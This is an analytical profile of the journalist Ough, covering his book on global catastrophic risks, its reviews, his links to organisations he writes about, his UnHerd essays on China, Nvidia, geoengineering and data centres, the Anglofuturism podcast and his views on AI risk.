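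Ough told forum readers that books are "less obviously a good medium than they used to be" for subjects that move quickly. The typeset pages of his book are dated 21 June 2025, and a lot has happened since then. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that there had been unauthorised access to GitHub, a code-storage site, during its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons it drew, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also reported the disclosure. A month later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit, calling the company's culture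 "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

### The reviews

Steven Poole reviewed the book in The Spectator's issue of 16 August 2025. He liked its "vim and colour" and enjoyed the geothermal chapter most, but found some of the jokes misjudged. The publisher now quotes the magazine as calling the book "Darkly entertaining", but Poole wrote "entertainingly dark".

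Poole's main complaint is that the book has too much about AI. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or how one would behave, that estimates of the chance of AI killing everyone are guesses, and that the fear is probably another apocalyptic cult. Ten days before the review, Ough had told the forum that some British journalists see people who worry about the long-term future as "sci-fi fantasists doing the bidding of Big Tech", a view that Poole's review comes close to.

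Poole is right that there is no agreed way to calculate such a probability, but that makes it hard to justify his conclusion that the other dangers in the book are much greater. Scientists can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts and eruptions by counting the traces they left. There is no similar record for AI, so a low estimate is as much of a guess as a high one.

Poole's complaint about present harms is stronger. He says that nobody in the book seems troubled by what existing AI does to students' thinking, to courts that receive made-up cases, or to artists whose work companies take without permission. The critics in the FHI chapter do not answer this, because they object to how the field studies future disasters. Poole is less convincing about the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, when the government announced that Anthropic would help to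 improve public services. He presumes that the company disliked the suggestion that AI might be unsafe, but his only evidence is the timing.

In a passage that appears in The Spectator's Australian edition but not on its British website, Poole says Ough assumes that because supervolcanoes and big asteroid strikes are so rare, we are fairly safe now and they are a problem for our descendants. Poole calls this irrational because disasters need not follow a regular timetable and one "could easily happen tomorrow".

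These disasters do not follow a timetable, but Ough's conclusion does not depend on one. Suppose eruptions happen at random, on average once every 10,000 years. However long ago the last one was, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 10,000 in any given year, 1 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over the next 10,000 years. Most of the danger therefore falls on our descendants, because they will live through many more years than we will. For an asteroid that strikes on average once every 100 million years, the chance in a century is about one in a million. Ough would be wrong to treat the present as a guaranteed gap between disasters, but he can reasonably think we are fairly safe. A 1 per cent chance of a global famine this century would still justify spending money on the problem.

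Another reviewer was less interested in geothermal power. On the forum, Ough quoted him as calling it "beyond my natural curiosities", and found it strange that anyone could fail to be excited by the subject. Ough did not name the reviewer, but it was not Poole, who liked that chapter best and whose review had not yet appeared. The line may have come from The Times, which also covered the book.

The book has an average rating of about 3.5 out of 5 on Goodreads, from 25 ratings. Several reviewers praise it as an introduction. One found Gottemoeller's slow treaty negotiations more absorbing than the glamorous projects, and wanted Ough to examine each subject at greater length. Another was exhausted after eight chapters.

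### Journalism or activism

When a forum reader asked what he hoped to achieve, Ough said he had no particular goals for the book, although he would like to live in a world safe from catastrophe. He called the book "a work of journalism rather than activism", except for some "loose talk" about how stupid it is not to build more nuclear power stations.

Ough's publisher describes him as "embedded" in the field and says his work there informs the book. One Goodreads reviewer, who says he is a friend of Ough's, called him a "cheerful embedded observer" and thought he brought a fresh perspective to a subject soured by scandal and politics. Another thought he chased after entrepreneurs and believed whatever they told him, particularly about geoengineering.

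Ough's closeness to his subjects got him material a stranger would probably have missed. Owen Cotton-Barratt let him read the resignation letter, and insiders told him how the government's AI policy took shape. He also used his access to publish things that embarrassed his subjects. A writer simply promoting the field would have left out the letter and would not have gone to a critic as harsh as Carla Cremer.

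The case against is strongest where Ough has worked with people who promote the same remedies. He has contributed research to Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on far-UVC, one of the defences in his pandemic chapter. On the forum he listed ARIA, the government's research agency, as a success without mentioning that he had been a consultant for it. Neither link means he was wrong about far-UVC or ARIA, but readers should know about such links, and the publisher's description of him doesn't mention them.

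He is more open about his bias on nuclear power, so readers can allow for it, but it may still have affected what he covered. A Goodreads reader complained that Ough talks up nuclear and geothermal power and dismisses solar power and batteries, even though he admits that solar has become very cheap. The reader also said that he ignores regulation altogether, which is unfair, because the book has chapters on arms treaties and AI governance. The complaint about energy is more convincing, because Ough had already been too confident about new drilling methods in his 2023 article.

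By Ough's own test, the book is mostly journalism, but a writer without a goal can still be partial. His sympathies are clearest when he likes an invention. He questions people who run institutions more closely than people who propose inventions.

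## UnHerd, Anglofuturism and his views on AI since 2025

By the time the book came out, Ough had a staff job again, at UnHerd. The earliest article on his author page there dates from 26 May 2025. Tremlett and Ough gave his title as senior editor when they announced their question session on 31 July, so he probably took the post that spring or summer. He still seems to hold it, since UnHerd printed the same title below one of his articles in August 2026 and published another on 2 December.

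UnHerd is an online magazine, generally right of centre, for people who "dare to think for themselves", according to its mission statement. Its owner, the financier Paul Marshall, bought The Spectator in September 2024, according to the London Review of Books' *Making Media Great Again*. The Spectator therefore had the same owner as Ough's employer when it reviewed his book the following summer, though Poole's review was critical enough to suggest that it was not written as a favour to him.

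### China, Nvidia and the climate

In *Is Sinofuturism coming for the West?* (2025), Ough argues that China is already carrying out the kind of national project that Anglofuturists in Britain only talk about. He takes the word "Sinofuturism" from the artist Lawrence Lek. Much of his evidence is about infrastructure, including China's Three Gorges Dam, a larger dam under way in Tibet, and a huge high-speed rail network. Britain, by contrast, cut its new high-speed line back to a link between Birmingham and the London suburbs, and spent £100 million on a shed to protect rare bats. William Matthews, of the think tank Chatham House, told Ough that China's real strength is its manufacturing capacity, which lets it use AI in logistics and supply chains.

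Ough acknowledges that the Three Gorges Dam displaced at least 1.4 million people and that Chinese manufacturing depends partly on forced labour. He wants Western governments to relearn long-term industrial planning without the cruelty. That lesson is hard to draw from his evidence, because he also attributes China's rise to cheap labour, stolen intellectual property and control of mineral supplies. He doesn't say how much planning would achieve without them.

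Near the end, Ough says it is not uncommon for AI researchers to think that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world indefinitely. Matthews expects slower progress and a lasting split between American and Chinese systems. Ough doesn't choose between these views, but says the prospect of Chinese domination "ought to focus the mind".

*Will Nvidia eat the world?* is about whether a country can control the AI it relies on. Ough (2025) watched Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, talk over President Macron on stage in Paris. Macron had helped broker a deal that would give Mistral, France's leading AI company, the use of Nvidia's newest chips, and he called it a fight for sovereignty. Ough points out that the seller is American and that Donald Trump could stop the exports with a single order. Only the United States and China come close to making both their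 own chips and their own models, so Ough calls true sovereignty "something approaching a mirage" for almost everyone else.

He still thinks France is right to try, and compares AI with oil and gas, where full independence is very difficult but partial dependence is much better than total dependence. The comparison understates the French case, because oil has to be replaced once it is burned, whereas chips already installed in France would keep working after an export ban, though they would fall behind newer ones. Renting models or storing data abroad is riskier, because a foreign government could cut off access at once. Ough imagines a future American president demanding a poor country's cobalt mines and threatening to shut it out of its own data. The investor Nathan Benaich told him of a slower danger, a "progressive loss of agency" as foreign models come to shape a country's economy, hospitals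 and politics.

*Earth scientists are playing with fire* came out on 17 July 2025, the same day as the book. In the article, Ough (2025) questions the taboo against interfering with the planet. He thinks warming of more than 2°C is nearly certain, but dismisses the idea that it will wipe out humanity. In his view, burning fossil fuels already amounts to geoengineering, and there is a good chance that some governments will seriously try to cool the planet with reflective particles within a few years.

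He acknowledges that such projects will probably go ahead without the consent of everyone they affect. Preventing one enormous eruption might mean causing smaller ones, which could harm people who never agreed to the plan. An employee of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory told him that the engineering needed to defuse a supervolcano was "just beyond description". On the climate, Ough lists changed weather patterns and acid rain among the dangers, but does not mention that the warming would return if the releases stopped. This omission bears on his point about consent, because a generation that began the releases would commit later ones to continuing them. He mentions ARIA's research programme in this field, again without saying that he had been a consultant for the agency.

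In October 2025 he published *MAGA's Dark Abundance mission*. "Abundance" is an American movement that wants government to make it easier to build homes, power stations and railways. The political scientist Steven Teles divides it into six kinds, including "dark abundance". The commentator Richard Hanania writes in *Abundance Should Not Erase the Traditional Republican* that dark abundance's right-wing supporters lean towards Trump's movement and worry about bureaucrats and China. Ough had expressed both worries in his essay on China, and he had devoted a podcast episode to dark abundance a month earlier, though his interest in the movement doesn't make him a supporter.

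### The Anglofuturism podcast

Anglofuturism is a current of British thought about a technologically ambitious future that draws on the country's heritage. Ough presents the podcast *Anglofuturism* with Calum Drysdale, an engineer and writer. They released their first episode on 8 May 2024, a year before Ough's first UnHerd article, and had made 69 by 5 October 2026.

Ough and Drysdale mix policy proposals with fantasy. They want less crime, handsome new housing, rocket launch sites in Cornwall and the North Sea, and Antarctic mines run by British colonists. They also promise Georgian townhouses on the moon and a small nuclear reactor under every village green, and claim to broadcast from a thatched space station. In April 2026 they announced from an allotment in Stroud that Anglofuturism was changing direction, and called Britain's obsession with growth delusional. The announcement was probably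 an April Fool's joke, since their guest that October ran a computing company.

Other episodes are more sober. In November 2024 Ough and Drysdale discussed making Britain "the compute capital of the world", with a great deal of the computing power that AI needs. In September 2025 they interviewed Rian Chad Whitton, a researcher on industrial policy, who said that Britain had the world's fourth-largest manufacturing base in 1999, and that high energy costs and economic orthodoxy had since dismantled it. Britain would have lost some of those factories to China's rise, which also comes up in the episode, even if its power had been cheap. But energy costs do affect the compute plan, because data centres need electricity day and night.

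On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ough set out what an effective altruist might dislike about Anglofuturism. It favours kinship, whereas an impartial person would give everyone's interests equal weight, and it could seem too whimsical "in a world that's on fire". He replied that effective altruism, despite its interest in the future, is not very good at picturing futures people want to live in or might feel at home in. He thinks Anglofuturism does this much better.

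This is a good answer to the charge of whimsy, because people may work harder for a future they can picture, even a silly one. It is a weaker answer to the charge of partiality, because a future based on kinship needs some account of who counts as kin, and Ough gives only part of one. He is not religious and sees no need for other Anglofuturists to be, although their pictures of the future draw on Britain's Christian heritage. He didn't say where people whose families arrived recently would fit in, which is a fair question because his essay on China had complained that the West was storing up problems by importing millions of migrants.

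Conservatives can object, from the other side, that without a cultural revival, new reactors and railways would only make the country more efficient. The interviewer on Thinking Class' *The Future Should Feel Like Home* raised this concern by asking both hosts whether the Britain they imagine "knows who built it and why it matters".

### Safe AI that people would not want

A forum reader asked Ough what people working on AI safety get wrong. He answered that AI might not cause extinction but still create a world "we wouldn't want to bring into existence". He gave the example of recommender algorithms, which choose the videos or posts people see next. He said these were already extractive and expected more powerful AI to make this worse. Developers often say they want AI to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ough wanted more attention to AI that is also "conducive to fulfilment", but said he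 had no idea what it would look like and did not want to invite nannying. He said friends at the Meaning Alignment Institute had done a lot of work on the problem.

The example is better than he made it sound. Suppose a company trains a recommender to maximise viewing time. The software learns from what each person watches, and if people keep watching things they later regret, it gets better at finding similar things. AI alignment would not help, because the system already does what its makers intend. Ough objects to such aims and to the businesses that choose them. His objection also partly answers Poole, who complained that nobody in the book seemed troubled by the harm existing AI does.

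To build something "conducive to fulfilment", developers would first have to decide whose idea of fulfilment counts. They could use what people choose in the moment, but recommender systems already do that. They could ask people weeks later whether the time was well spent, which is closer to what Ough means. But the answers would be few and slow to arrive, and a system trained to improve them might learn to lower people's expectations instead of improving their lives. Or developers could define a good life themselves, which is the nannying he wants to avoid.

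Even with a good measure, it would be unclear what the system should do when someone asks for something likely to make them unhappy. Always complying would mean serving the impulse again, and refusing would mean overruling an adult. The system could ask people in advance what they want from it and hold them to that only as long as they agree, but this would not help with effects on a whole society, such as the loss of work that people find meaningful. Ough has identified a real gap in the definition of safe AI but does not say how to fill it.

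He gave more definite advice about journalism. Besides recommending stories, he told aspiring reporters that their careers would depend most on original reporting, and that as an editor he cared more about an original treatment than an interesting topic. He suggested telling a story as one would in a pub, keeping only the parts people find most interesting. This suits unfamiliar risks, which readers would otherwise skip, but it tends to leave out the evidence of how likely a risk is, because that is rarely the most interesting part.

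Another reader asked what a second book on catastrophic risk would cover. Ough said it felt less obvious than it used to that the West was on the right track, or that progress was more or less bound to happen. He was unsure whether this counted as a global catastrophic risk, but thought it his most likely next subject. He said his recent writing reflected the concern, and the essays on China and Nvidia do show it. The change was gradual, since the podcast had been running for more than a year, and in the autumn of 2026 he was writing about both this subject and catastrophic risk.

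### Data centres and the alarm of 2026

In *Must data centers be so ugly?*, Ough (2026) tries to explain why the public loathes data centres. He begins with a supercomputer in a former chapel in Barcelona, but this is an exception. Most data centres are windowless grey boxes, and he thinks they express the indifference that people fear from the companies that own them. He accepts the complaints about noise, the small number of permanent jobs and low-quality AI videos, but thinks those about water and energy are overstated.

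Ough's argument about energy relies on the tiny share that data centres now use in Western countries. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use worldwide to double by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), so objectors have some reason to look beyond the present share.

Ough wants data centres that people could be proud of, as they are of Battersea Power Station. He doubts that the Royal Institute of British Architects is the right partner for the government's design contest, because he thinks its main prize rewards blandness. But better-looking buildings would not be enough for him. He says the dispute is really about what AI is for and, returning to his worry about fulfilment, that a world transformed by AI would not necessarily have human dignity at its heart.

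He also thinks American hostility to data centres gives countries like Britain an opening, and cites as evidence $85 billion of American projects cancelled since 2023. But Britain was not taking the opening. Microsoft had pulled out of a planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, which was to hold 23,000 Nvidia chips. *Why is Britain blocking AI?* (Ough, 2026) blames British dysfunction. Ough concedes that such sites create few jobs, but argues that they keep sensitive data in the country, help industries such as banking that need servers close by, and give Britain a little bargaining power.

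By then he had returned to writing about extinction. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, some critics called the alarm a campaign by people with money in AI. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, gives at length their argument that frightened politicians would pass rules so expensive that only the existing companies could afford to comply. The researcher Parker Thayer found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's post in its first minutes, and that some of their funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

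Ough gives sceptics much more space here than in his 2023 profile of Marius Hobbhahn, which included no sceptics. But Thayer's evidence is weak. People who already feared extinction would have shared the post quickly without anyone organising them, and a campaign to help Anthropic would be unlikely to accuse the company of gambling with people's lives.

In November, technology failures hit Apple, Microsoft, Chase bank, American air traffic and the National Security Agency within about a week. In *The threat of AI apocalypse*, Ough (2026) writes that this was "not happenstance" and connects it with a broader trend in advanced AI, though he sets aside the air-traffic failure, which officials traced to a router in Arkansas. He also reports that the National Security Agency attributed its failure to "routine maintenance" and that other organisations blamed botched updates. AI could still have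 contributed indirectly, for instance if engineers were rushing out fixes for flaws that AI had helped to find, but several failures in one week do not show that it did.

Ough's newest article, *Analogue Andy doesn't get AI* (2026), is about the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who admitted that AI had become far more prominent during his four months in office. Ough replies that Downing Street had been discussing it for years. An unnamed source told him that officials had briefed Burnham many times but that Burnham wasn't particularly interested. Ough also criticises Burnham for breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had nurtured the government's best work on AI. This complicates Ough's remark on the forum that ARIA and the AI Security Institute succeeded outside the normal bureaucracy, because the institute was part of that department, an ordinary ministry.

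Ough mocks Burnham for being about to discover that Britain should capture AI's benefits while reducing its risks, though Ough's own position is close to that. On the forum, he had imagined effective altruists and enthusiasts for progress working together to make AI "go well without going badly".

Ough has given no known estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe and no known date for superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many researchers publish such odds, commonly 10 or 20 per cent and sometimes far more. Ough ended his Nvidia essay with a conditional, "If the doomers are correct", and did not say whether they are. He mostly asks governments for long-term industrial plans, some control over the AI their countries depend on, and data centres that people can bear to look at. He is not on record as calling for a pause in AI development,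 a licensing system or a ban.
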